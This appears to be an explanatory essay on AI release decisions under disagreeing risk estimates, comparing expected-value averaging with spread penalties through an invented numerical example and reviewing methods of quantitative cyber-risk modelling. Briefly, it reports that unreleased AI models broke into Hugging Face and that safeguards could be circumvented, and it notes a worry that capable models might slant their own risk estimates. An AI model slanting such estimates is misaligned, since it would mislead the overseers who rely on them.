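# Releasing an AI model when risk estimates disagree: expected value compared with penalties for spread

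## The release decision and a numerical example

A developer that has trained a new AI model must decide who may use it and which capabilities to leave switched on. A regulator may also have a say. The choice is hard when the model could do serious harm and competent people disagree about how likely that harm is. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers more than one way to handle such disagreement. The simplest is to average the estimates of danger and take the option with the best average result. A more cautious method starts from the same average but penalizes an option for how much its result varies from one estimate to the next. The two methods can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

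A developer has roughly three options. Full release makes the AI model available to anyone who wants it. Staged release gives it to a few users, or gives many users a restricted version, and widens access as evidence comes in. Holding back keeps it inside the company. In practice, developers can choose among finer variations. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the available strategies in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They add that a developer who still finds the risk unacceptable after adding safeguards should add more, halt deployment or recall the AI model from the market.

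Developers used several of these options in the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, its next model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September, after more tests, the company was surer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" under the company's own safety framework. This means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then gave Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government, and planned to widen access once it was confident about the balance between defensive benefit and misuse. Google also kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general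 public at first, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the end of November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced AI models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI's August statement is the closest of these to the problem here, because the company slowed a release over a danger it could neither confirm nor rule out. People inside the companies disagree too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control the most advanced AI models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. These accounts are decent evidence that informed people close to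 the same AI models reach very different conclusions, though unnamed sources cannot settle who is right.

### Known and unknown probabilities

Suppose everyone agreed that a release carried exactly a 1% chance of catastrophe. The outcome would be uncertain, but the odds would be known. If credible estimates instead ranged from 0.1% to 4%, the odds would be uncertain too. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described two thought experiments that distinguish these situations in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

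One thought experiment uses two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds only red and black balls, but in an undisclosed proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball and win $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather draw from the known urn whichever colour they bet on. No probabilities fit those choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one.

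The other experiment uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds yellow as a winning colour to both sides of the first, which should not reverse anyone's ranking. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, give the usual explanation. Red wins with a known chance of one third, whereas black's chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. "Black or yellow" wins with a known chance of two thirds, whereas the chance of "red or yellow" could be anything from one third to one. People choose the bet with the known chance even though the range for the other bet is centred on that same value.

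Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, which means disliking uncertainty about which probabilities are right more than uncertainty with known probabilities. People who are indifferent between the bets are ambiguity neutral, and the minority who prefer the unknown urn are ambiguity loving. Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking people, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experimenters confirmed the typical pattern. Many of the people Ellsberg asked, including the statistician Leonard Savage, kept to their choices even after he showed them that those choices broke Savage's rules of consistent choice.

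Ellsberg meant his idea to apply beyond urns. He expected ambiguity wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or "where expressed expectations of different individuals differ widely", and he gave the results of research and development as an example. Disagreement over a release fits that description well. The urn experiments cannot settle whether a developer *ought* to choose as most people do in them.

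A decision-maker can still put probabilities on the rival estimates. Ellsberg assumed for the sake of argument that people can always do so. Frank Knight, the economist who made the distinction between "risk" and "uncertainty" famous in 1921, thought that they do it routinely. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that by "uncertainty" Knight meant only that there is no objective basis for measuring the odds. The dispute is about what to do after assigning the probabilities.

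### Four estimates and three options

The following example is invented. Its numbers describe no real AI model, and its units of value are arbitrary.

A developer takes four risk estimates seriously, which together form the ensemble. Each is a complete account of how likely and how severe harm from a release would be. In all four, the harm worth worrying about is a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units, but its probability under full release is 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 4%, depending on the estimate. The developer has no reason to trust one estimate more than another, so it assigns each a probability weight of one quarter.

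Full release would bring 20 units of benefit. Staged release would bring 6 units and carry a tenth of the danger of full release. Holding the model back would bring no benefit and add no danger.

The net value of an option is its benefit minus its expected harm, calculated under one risk estimate. Write *b* for the benefit, *pᵢ* for the chance of catastrophe in estimate *i*, and *s* for the share of the danger that the option carries (1 for full release, 0.1 for staged release, 0 for holding back). Then:

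*vᵢ = b − s × pᵢ × 1,000*

Under the 1% estimate, full release has a net value of 20 − 10 = 10, and staged release has a net value of 6 − 1 = 5.

| Chance of catastrophe under full release | Full release | Staged release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4% | −20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6** | **4.6** | **0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **15.35** | **1.535** | **0** |

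To get the average, *m*, multiply each net value by its weight *wᵢ* and add up the results:

*m = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄*

For full release that is (19 + 15 + 10 − 20) / 4 = 6.

The variance measures how far the net values lie from their average. Take each net value's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares with the same weights:

*variance = w₁(v₁ − m)² + w₂(v₂ − m)² + w₃(v₃ − m)² + w₄(v₄ − m)²*

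The distances for full release are 13, 9, 4 and −26. Their squares are 169, 81, 16 and 676, which average to a variance of 235.5. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 15.35. It is often easier to work with because it is in the original units. For staged release the variance is 2.355 and the standard deviation is 1.535, a tenth of the figure for full release, because the danger is a tenth as large.

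The standard deviation in the table measures only the disagreement between estimates. It leaves out the uncertainty that would remain even if everyone accepted the 1% estimate. Under that estimate, the expected net value is 10, but the actual result would be either 20 if nothing goes wrong or −980 if the catastrophe happens.

The column of zeros also rests on an assumption, because the example treats holding back as a baseline and measures the other options from there. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased AI models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. If the developer would use the AI model internally in any case, the dangers of internal use are the same in all three columns and cancel out, unless holding back leads to heavier use inside the company. Competition could also change the baseline.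 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against stopping development altogether partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, in an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Where the rules part

The expected-value rule is to choose the option with the highest weighted average net value. Full release scores 6, staged release 4.6 and holding back 0, so full release is the best option under this rule, 1.4 units ahead of staged release.

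Full release also beats staged release under three of the four estimates, so a simple count of estimates would favour it too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic comparison of public release with release to cyber defenders first, uses a count of this kind. It drew the uncertain quantities at random 150 times for each of several steps from one AI model to the next, and defender-first release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. Such a figure shows how often an option wins, but not by how much. In the invented example, staged release wins by 22 units under one estimate, while full release wins by 13.1, 9.5 and 5 under the other three.

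Now subtract a spread penalty, an amount that grows with the disagreement over an option's net value. The simplest version gives each option the score

*average − k × standard deviation*

where *k*, the penalty strength, says how much average value the decision-maker would give up to avoid one unit of spread. At *k* = 0 this is the expected-value rule again. At *k* = 0.05 full release still leads, by 5.23 to 4.52. At *k* = 0.2 it has fallen to 2.93, while staged release has barely moved, at 4.29. The two are level where the penalty exactly uses up the 1.4 units by which full release leads on average:

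*6 − 15.35k = 4.6 − 1.535k, so k = 1.4 / 13.81 ≈ 0.10*

Above that value, the cautious rule selects staged release. Some versions of the rule penalise the variance instead, a form that economists derive from a decision-maker's aversion to ambiguity. These versions switch to staged release at a penalty strength of about 0.006, which looks smaller only because the variance is in squared units.

The example switches at *k* = 0.10, which is a fairly mild level of ambiguity aversion by rough comparison with the urns. Suppose someone thinks every mix in the unknown urn, from no red balls to 100, is equally likely. For her, a bet that pays $100 if she draws red from that urn is worth $50 on average, with a standard deviation of about $29 across the possible mixes. At *k* = 0.10 she would mark the bet down by about $2.90, so she would still prefer the known urn if it held only 48 red balls. Ellsberg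 found that many people would stay with the known urn at 49 red balls to 51 black, which by the same calculation takes a *k* of at least 0.03. However, people's attitudes to $100 bets may not be the right guide for catastrophes.

When caution is very strong, with *k* above about 3.0, staged release scores below zero and the rule selects holding back, even though staged release has a positive net value under all four estimates.

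The developer's choice between full and staged release thus depends on how heavily it penalizes disagreement, and none of the risk estimates includes that number. Before setting it, the developer has to decide whether disagreement should count against an option at all and, if so, whether better-than-expected outcomes should count against it as well as worse ones.

Ellsberg has an exasperated follower of Savage object that penalizing disagreement is "double-counting", because the average already includes the bad possibilities, with whatever weight the decision-maker thought they deserved. The complaint has force in the example. Including the 4% estimate has already lowered the average for full release from 14.7 to 6, and the penalty then counts the same estimate against full release again. Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker replies that he knows how little his "best judgment" rests on. He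 would back it for pennies, but when the stakes are high he prefers an option whose value depends less on which estimate is right, provided that he gives up little on average. Staged release is such an option in the example, and choosing it means giving up 1.4 units on average. The question also arises in practice. Regulatory documents on advanced AI require safety margins to cover uncertain assessments, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often fail to build them in.

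The standard deviation includes good surprises as well as bad ones, so it counts net values of 19 and −20 both as departures from the average of 6. The three estimates under which release turns out better than average contribute 28% of the variance of full release. A developer worried about catastrophe may see no reason to penalize an option because one estimate makes it look unusually safe. A one-sided penalty, which counts only results below the average or below some target, would penalize full release for the 4% estimate alone.

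## Where rival estimates of danger come from and what their spread measures

The developer in the invented example starts with four percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Nobody can observe this chance directly, so analysts build each estimate from many smaller guesses. Whether the developer should penalize the gaps between the estimates depends partly on how the analysts made them.

Tests provide only part of the information needed to estimate an AI model's danger. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, shows what the model can do, but the harm also depends on who gets hold of it, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

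### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin with a scenario: one kind of attacker using one kind of attack on one kind of target. They multiply how often someone tries it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. For deliberate attacks they split the frequency into two parts, which gives:

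*expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one of the nine, a gang breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copies and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The team first estimated a baseline, the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. They put the most likely number of such gangs at 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. They put the most likely number of attempts per gang per year at 200, with a 5th percentile of 75 and a 95th percentile of 500.

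The figure of 10 rests on several assumptions. The team supposes that there are about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others in return for a share of the takings, and that about 200 of these are gangs of roughly ten people with suitable skills. It then keeps the 40% that target companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between an estimate of 150, based on how many attacks a ten-person gang has time for, and one of 350, worked back from records of successful attacks.

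The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year, while the two low figures give 75 and the two high figures give 20,000. The two quantities are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but reasonable people's estimates could still differ severalfold even before considering AI.

The team estimates the attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and treating every step as necessary. It then multiplies the chances of the steps, each conditional on the one before. Small changes compound, so raising the chance of each step in a five-step attack from 80% to 90% raises the attacker's overall chance from 33% to 59%.

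The remaining quantity is uplift, the amount that an AI model adds to the baseline. The team asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that a given benchmark task was the hardest an AI model could solve, and to estimate each number in the ransomware scenario if the gangs had that model. There were 50 questions, covering ten numbers at five levels of task difficulty. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They compared their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again. This took so much expert time that for the other eight scenarios the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to simulate five invented experts instead.

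A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology paper that the results vary only because of uncertainty about the right numbers, not because of chance in how a given year turns out. Each result is in effect a complete risk estimate, so the simulation produces a large ensemble of estimates, and their spread is the kind of disagreement that a spread penalty applies to.

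For a release decision, this method also needs the chance that attackers get full use of the AI model. The cyber report assumes that they can, because people could still get around the safeguards on leading AI models when the team wrote it. Murray and colleagues suggest that, as safeguards improve, estimates should be multiplied by this chance. The invented example uses *s* for this purpose and treats its value for staged release, 0.1, as known. If restrictions removed only half of the danger (*s* = 0.5), staged release would be worth −14 instead of 2 under the 4% estimate. People can therefore disagree about how much each release option reduces the danger, as well as about the AI model itself.

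The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. That seems right, because the results depend heavily on figures like the 700 affiliates. Still, outsiders can find and dispute those figures, which they can't do when an estimate is given only as "4%".

### A network of causes

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. For instance, whether a phishing email gets through might depend on whether the attacker wrote it with AI and whether the victim's filter uses AI, so the table would hold four probabilities, one for each combination. When there is new evidence about one variable, such as a test of the filter, Bayes'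 rule updates the probabilities of the variables connected to it.

Murray and colleagues also run their calculation on a Bayesian network, so the two methods differ more in what they describe than in their mathematics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, compares them. The scenario method follows one attack from start to finish and produces a figure such as annual damage in dollars. The network method includes the surrounding system, including defences, and produces the probability that a threat crosses a threshold for action. Covering the wider system takes more work, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other, because its arrows cannot form a loop.

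The phishing case study in *Toward Risk Thresholds* demonstrates how to turn qualitative worries into measurable variables, but it does not offer a single definitive threshold. A developer who wanted to combine estimates from both methods in one ensemble would also have to convert them into the same unit. The probability of crossing a threshold doesn't specify how much damage would follow, so someone has to estimate the damage, and different people will give different estimates.

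### How far the estimators disagree

Both methods rely on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that this is because AI-enabled attacks have few precedents, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, whereas advanced AI systems, according to the workshop paper, have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings.

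Both the human experts and the simulated ones answered the questions about the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. When Murray and colleagues multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk from AI could be more than ten times as large with the human figures as with the simulated ones.

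This was one scenario with nine people, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The two groups disagreed much less about whether an attack would work than about how many people would try it and what it would cost, and more testing of the AI model would not settle those last two questions.

The human experts also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. For each expert, the team measured the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some outlying guesses came with narrow ranges. A developer who weighted experts by their stated confidence would risk giving more weight to the overconfident ones.

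The human experts' estimates of quantities differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Spread is therefore likely to be widest for the most capable AI models, whose release matters most. The simulated experts' ranges did not widen in the same way, so a developer who relied on the simulated experts alone could conclude that people understand the most advanced AI models about as well as current ones.

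The width of a range can even move the average. In two of the nine scenarios the cyber report found that current AI *lowers* the risk, which is odd. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other part is that they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the team uses a distribution whose mean is

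*(lower bound + 4 × most likely value + upper bound) / 6*

If experts estimate between 1 and 40 attackers, with 10 most likely, the mean is 13.5. If they narrow the bounds to 5 and 15 but keep the same best guess, the mean falls by about a quarter, to 10. The average in the expected-value rule therefore already depends on how uncertain the experts say they are.

### One good estimate or several

Even with this much disagreement, the workshop paper argues for keeping several estimates rather than paying for one very good one. The workshop's participants were coming to think that different questions need differently built estimates, since one designed to show whether a danger has passed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would reduce it most. Estimates that rest on different assumptions can also be compared. If they agree, that is a reason for confidence, and if they diverge,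 the gap shows which assumptions matter.

Jackson and colleagues add that agreement on the ranking of options may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. Two estimates of annual damage can be far apart and still put the same safeguard first. The invented example shows how far this goes. The estimates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% differ by a factor of ten but rank the options alike. The 4% estimate is only four times the 1% one, yet it moves full release from first place to last. Full and staged release are level where

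*20 − 1,000p = 6 − 100p*, so *p ≈ 1.56%*

Any single estimate ranks those two options according to whether it falls above or below 1.56%. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% therefore give the same ranking, but the difference between them still adds to the spread and so increases a spread penalty. In the example the increase is small, because 96% of the variance of full release comes from the gap between the 4% estimate and the other three. If all the estimates in an ensemble gave the same ranking but differed in size, all of the spread would come from disagreement that doesn't affect the ranking.

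Keeping several estimates means deciding how to combine them. The workshop paper recommends looking to Bayesian model averaging, a technique from statistics that climate scientists, epidemiologists and weather forecasters use. (The "models" in the name are rival forecasts or estimates, not AI models.) It starts with a weight for each estimate and revises the weights according to how well each one predicted what then happened:

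*new wᵢ = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄)*

Here *Lᵢ* is the probability of the observed result under estimate *i*. The combined forecast averages the individual forecasts using the new weights.

The developer would learn fairly little from a run of safe releases. Suppose it could look back on ten earlier releases, each as dangerous as this one, and none had led to catastrophe. The chance of that record is 99% under the 0.1% estimate and 66% under the 4% estimate. The weight on the 4% estimate falls from 25% to 19%, and the average for full release rises from 6 to 8.2. The developer would learn much more from a single release that ended in catastrophe, the outcome it is trying to prevent. That would instead raise the weight from 25% to 71% and lower the average from 6 to −10.8.

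Weather forecasters can weight rival forecasts by past accuracy, because tomorrow's weather soon shows which was better. This gives better-calibrated probabilities than the raw set of forecasts. The method needs frequent outcomes, estimates that all assign probabilities to those outcomes, and a past that resembles the future. There are no such outcomes for catastrophes caused by AI, and each new AI model differs from the last. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of an estimate instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Such trials are worth running, but the number of attackers and the size of the damage would remain a matter of judgement. For now, the weights in an ensemble of AI risk estimates mostly reflect somebody's initial choice.

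The result of weighting estimates equally depends on which estimates one counts as separate. Suppose a second group publishes a 4% estimate that it has largely copied from the first. With five estimates at one fifth each, full release averages 0.8 and staged release 4.08, so the expected-value rule now selects staged release, even though nobody has learned anything about the AI model. If the second group had copied the 0.1% estimate instead, the average for full release would have risen to 8.6, and its standard deviation would have dropped from 15.35 to 14.7. The sensible fix is to have the copy and the original share one weight, but that requires knowing which groups relied on others' estimates.

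### What the spread leaves out

The variance of 235.5 for full release excludes within-estimate variance, which is the luck that remains under any single estimate. For an estimate with probability *p*, this is *1,000² × p × (1 − p)*. It averages about 13,570 over the four estimates, so disagreement makes up less than 2% of the total variance in the outcome of full release. A penalty on disagreement does not apply to the rest. Anyone who wants protection against bad luck at known odds has to add it separately, for instance by giving catastrophe a larger loss than 1,000.

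Spread is also a poor guide to how wrong the estimates are. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) explains why for machine-learning predictions, by splitting the expected loss of a set of predictions into the variance between them, the uncertainty inside each one, and the distance of their average from the truth. The predictions are enough to calculate the first two, but calculating the third also requires knowing the truth.

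The same arithmetic works for the invented example. The four estimates average 1.4%. If the true chance of catastrophe were 5%, their average squared error would be

*15.32 = (5 − 1.4)² + 2.36*

in squared percentage points. The developer can see only the 2.36, which is the variance between the estimates. The other 12.96 comes from all four being too low, and it would be just as large if the estimates agreed perfectly.

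Estimates err together when they share data or assumptions. Suppose that each of *n* estimates has an error with variance *σ²*, that the errors average out to zero in the long run, and that the errors of any two estimates have correlation *ρ*. Then:

*expected variance between the estimates = σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n*

*variance of the error in their average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n*

If four estimates have independent errors, each with variance σ², the expected variance among the estimates is 0.75σ² and the error variance of their average is 0.25σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected variance among the estimates falls to a fifth of that, 0.15σ², while the error variance of the average rises to 0.85σ², making the average much less reliable. A spread penalty would therefore be smallest where the analysts had all read the same reports and made the same mistake.

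In the ransomware scenario, for example, the low, middle and high figures for the number of gangs all start from the same 700 affiliates. The team reached 700 largely by assuming that other leading ransomware suppliers resembled one well-documented group, LockBit. If the true number of affiliates were 2,000, all three figures would be too low by the same factor, and the range from 1 to 40 does not allow for that error.

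An estimate can also go wrong when the quantities in it are correlated. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, and more criminals may join in when attacks become easier. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45. According to the workshop paper, most current estimates treat the quantities as independent because estimating all the correlations would add more guesses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the correlation between the chance of success and the number of attackers. When the two rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the expected damage.

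Some dangers appear in none of the estimates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note that cyberattacks can spread across connected systems and that attackers adapt, which quickly makes past data obsolete. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues assign zero probability, for simplicity, to routes to harm that they have not described. They also concede that their choice of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack over new ones, such as attacks in which an AI agent is the attacker, but judge that new kinds are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Within that time, unreleased AI models broke into Hugging Face. One break-in does not prove them wrong about total damage, but it shows how soon a scenario considered marginal can happen. The workshop participants thought that many current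 methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk.

Suppose someone adds a fifth estimate to the example, which includes a route to catastrophe that the others missed and puts the chance under full release at 20%. Under that estimate, full release is worth 20 − 200 = −180. With equal weights, the average for full release drops from 6 to −31.2, and the average for staged release falls to 0.88, less than one unit above holding back. The objection that a single odd estimate can swing a spread penalty therefore applies to averaging too.

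The 20% estimate can change the recommendation with far less than a fifth of the weight. If the original four estimates share the remaining weight equally, full release has the same expected value as staged release when the 20% estimate gets a weight of 0.84%, and the same as holding back when it gets 3.2%. No one can tell from the evidence described here whether a pessimistic estimate deserves a weight of 0.5% or 1%, yet the expected-value rule favors full release over staged release at 0.5% and staged release over full release at 1%.

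Estimates can leave out good outcomes too. Murray and colleagues describe in detail how attackers would use AI, but say they have not examined how defenders would respond as closely. If a fifth estimate assumed that full release would help defenders so much that its net value was +100, adding it to the original four would raise the average from 6 to 24.8 and the standard deviation from 15.35 to 40. A symmetrical penalty would count all of that spread against release, even though the increase came from a favorable estimate.

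Whoever chooses the estimates therefore has a lot of power over the result, and many of those people have a stake in it. The workshop paper warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks of their systems as low. It also says that asking AI models to estimate the dangers of AI models is circular, and that more capable models might one day slant their answers. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic estimates and outsiders to challenge them, and the paper says that no organisation should audit a developer to which it has provided services. Such independence matters even more under a spread penalty. A developer who gets the 4% estimate dropped from the example benefits both from a higher average for full release, which returns to 14.7, and from a lower standard deviation, which falls to 3.7.

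## What the expected-value rule does with disagreement

Once a developer has chosen an ensemble and its weights, the expected-value rule uses very little of the information in the ensemble. For a single release with one possible catastrophe, it uses only the weighted average probability of that catastrophe from it.

### One release, one probability

Net value falls in a straight line as the chance of catastrophe rises, so averaging the net values gives the same answer as averaging the chances first:

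*average net value = b − s × 1,000 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄)*

The four estimates in the invented example average 1.4%, so full release scores 20 − 14 = 6. If all four analysts had said 1.4%, full release would still score 6 and staged release would still score 4.6, so a developer who follows the rule would treat the two situations as equivalent.

More caution about catastrophe doesn't change this. Suppose the developer thinks a loss of 1,000 is so serious that it should count as 2,000. Full release then scores 20 − 28 = −8 and staged release 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, so the developer switches to staged release. But it would switch whether the analysts disagreed or all said 1.4%. The same is true of any expected-utility rule, meaning any rule that assigns each outcome a utility (a number for how good or bad it is) and averages the utilities by their probabilities:

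*score = (1 − p) × utility without catastrophe + p × utility with catastrophe*

However low the second utility is, the score is still a straight line in *p*, and only the average of *p* matters.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a textbook chapter on decision theory for economists, notes that this way of ranking options assumes "full confidence" in both the weights and the estimates. Savage, whose axioms are the best-known defence of the rule, knew that people often lack such confidence. In a 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in the chapter, he wrote that he would adopt a good mathematical treatment of vagueness if he knew of one, but despaired of finding it.

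The rule also requires a particular way of pooling, or combining several probabilities into one. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, instead of the probabilities themselves, gives 0.67% in the example, because measured by ratio 0.1% is about as far below the middle as 4% is above it. This raises the score of full release to 13.3. The method might suit four noisy guesses at the same quantity, but not four rival accounts that each have one chance in four of being right, since the 4% estimate alone then adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

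If the estimates also disagree about the size of the loss, the developer has to multiply probability by loss within each estimate and then average the results. Suppose the analysts put the loss at 400, 800, 800 and 2,000 units, with the most pessimistic about probability also the most pessimistic about damage. The average loss is still 1,000 and the average probability still 1.4%, which multiply to 14. But the expected harms from the individual estimates are 0.4, 4, 8 and 80, which average 23.1, so full release is now worth −3.1.

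### Fifty years of exposure

The same order of calculation also matters when a danger recurs. Suppose the four percentages are estimates of the chance of catastrophe in each year that the AI model remains available, and that the same estimate is correct every year. If an estimate *p* is correct, the chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is *(1 − p)⁵⁰*.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | Chance of 50 years without one |
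|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 4% | 13% |
| **Average of the four results** | **62%** |
| **Constant 1.4%** | **49%** |

Over one year the two bottom rows would be identical, at 98.6%. Over two years, disagreement adds exactly the variance of the four probabilities:

*average of (1 − p)² = (1 − average p)² + variance of p*

The addition is tiny at first, about 0.02 percentage points, but it reaches 12 points by year 50.

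Bayes' rule also shows why, because each safe year is evidence against the 4% estimate. After 50 safe years, that estimate's weight has fallen from 25% to 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the following year has fallen from 1.4% to 0.65%, whereas a known, constant risk of 1.4% would stay the same. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that compounding a 1% yearly risk of war for a century is a mistake, because someone who starts with that estimate might well lower it after 50 years of peace. *Hazard and Survival* makes the same point with a tumour that has a 2% yearly chance of turning malignant. The risk over five years depends on whether every patient faces 2% or whether 2% is an average over patients with different risks.

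Over very long periods, the most optimistic estimate largely determines the average chance of survival. After 500 years that average is 17%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the 0.1% estimate. A constant annual risk of 1.4% would leave a chance of survival below 0.1%. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* cites a similar result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman, in which the lowest plausible discount rate determines the average rate in the long run.

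Disagreement can change a release decision. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units and can happen only once, the expected loss over 50 years is 384 units when the analysts disagree and 506 when they all say 1.4%. A release with a fixed total benefit of 450 units would therefore be worthwhile only when the analysts disagree. Here disagreement counts in favour of release, whereas a spread penalty would count it against release.

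The effect depends on the same estimate being right every year. If the developer replaced the AI model each year with one whose danger was unrelated to its predecessor's, each year would carry an independent 1.4% chance, and the 50-year figure would be 49%. Real releases probably fall between these two cases, since attackers keep many of their habits while each new AI model brings new abilities.

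### Reasons for averaging

Savage's main argument for averaging is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some circumstances, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is. The choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's one-urn bets violate this principle, and so does a rule that penalizes spread.

Suppose the developer must choose between two safeguards that work equally well unless the 1% or the 4% estimate is right:

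| Estimate | Net value with safeguard A | Net value with safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 |
| 4% | −2 | 2 |

The expected-value rule favours safeguard A by half a unit, whatever value the two safeguards share. With a spread penalty of *k* = 0.3, the choice depends on that shared value. A scores higher, 9.28 to 8.94, when the shared value is 20, but B scores higher, 3.24 to 2.73, when it is 4.

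Someone who dislikes spread can reply that the shared number matters to them. When it is 20, the developer's results vary widely under both safeguards, and A adds little to the total variation. When it is 4, A causes nearly all of the variation. The sure-thing principle assumes that this difference is irrelevant, so the principle alone is unlikely to convince anyone who cares about it.

The argument from exploitability is harder to dismiss. Suppose the developer plans to install A, but will find out before installing a safeguard whether the correct estimate is one of the two lower ones or one of the two higher ones. If it is one of the higher two, each of those gets a weight of one half. A then averages 4 with a standard deviation of 6, for a score of 2.2, while B averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, for a score of 2.7, so the developer abandons its plan and installs B.

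A supplier could profit from this by letting the developer either commit to B today or pay 0.2 units to keep the choice open. The developer pays, because A minus the fee scores 9.08 and B scores 8.94. If the news is bad, it then installs B anyway and is 0.2 units worse off under every estimate than if it had committed to B at the start. A developer who follows the expected-value rule prefers A both before and after the news, so the supplier can't exploit it this way.

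The trick works only on someone who doesn't foresee their own change of mind and can't commit to A. For a regulator, the timing of evidence is probably the more realistic worry. If its decision depends on the order in which it receives evidence, a developer could influence that decision by choosing when to hand over test results.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums another way, by asking how a society should rank options when its members disagree. He assumed that the society and each of its members follow an expected-utility rule when choosing between lotteries with known odds, and that the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the society's score for an option must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If risk estimates take the place of the members, the developer's score must be a weighted sum of the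 net values, with nothing subtracted for spread.

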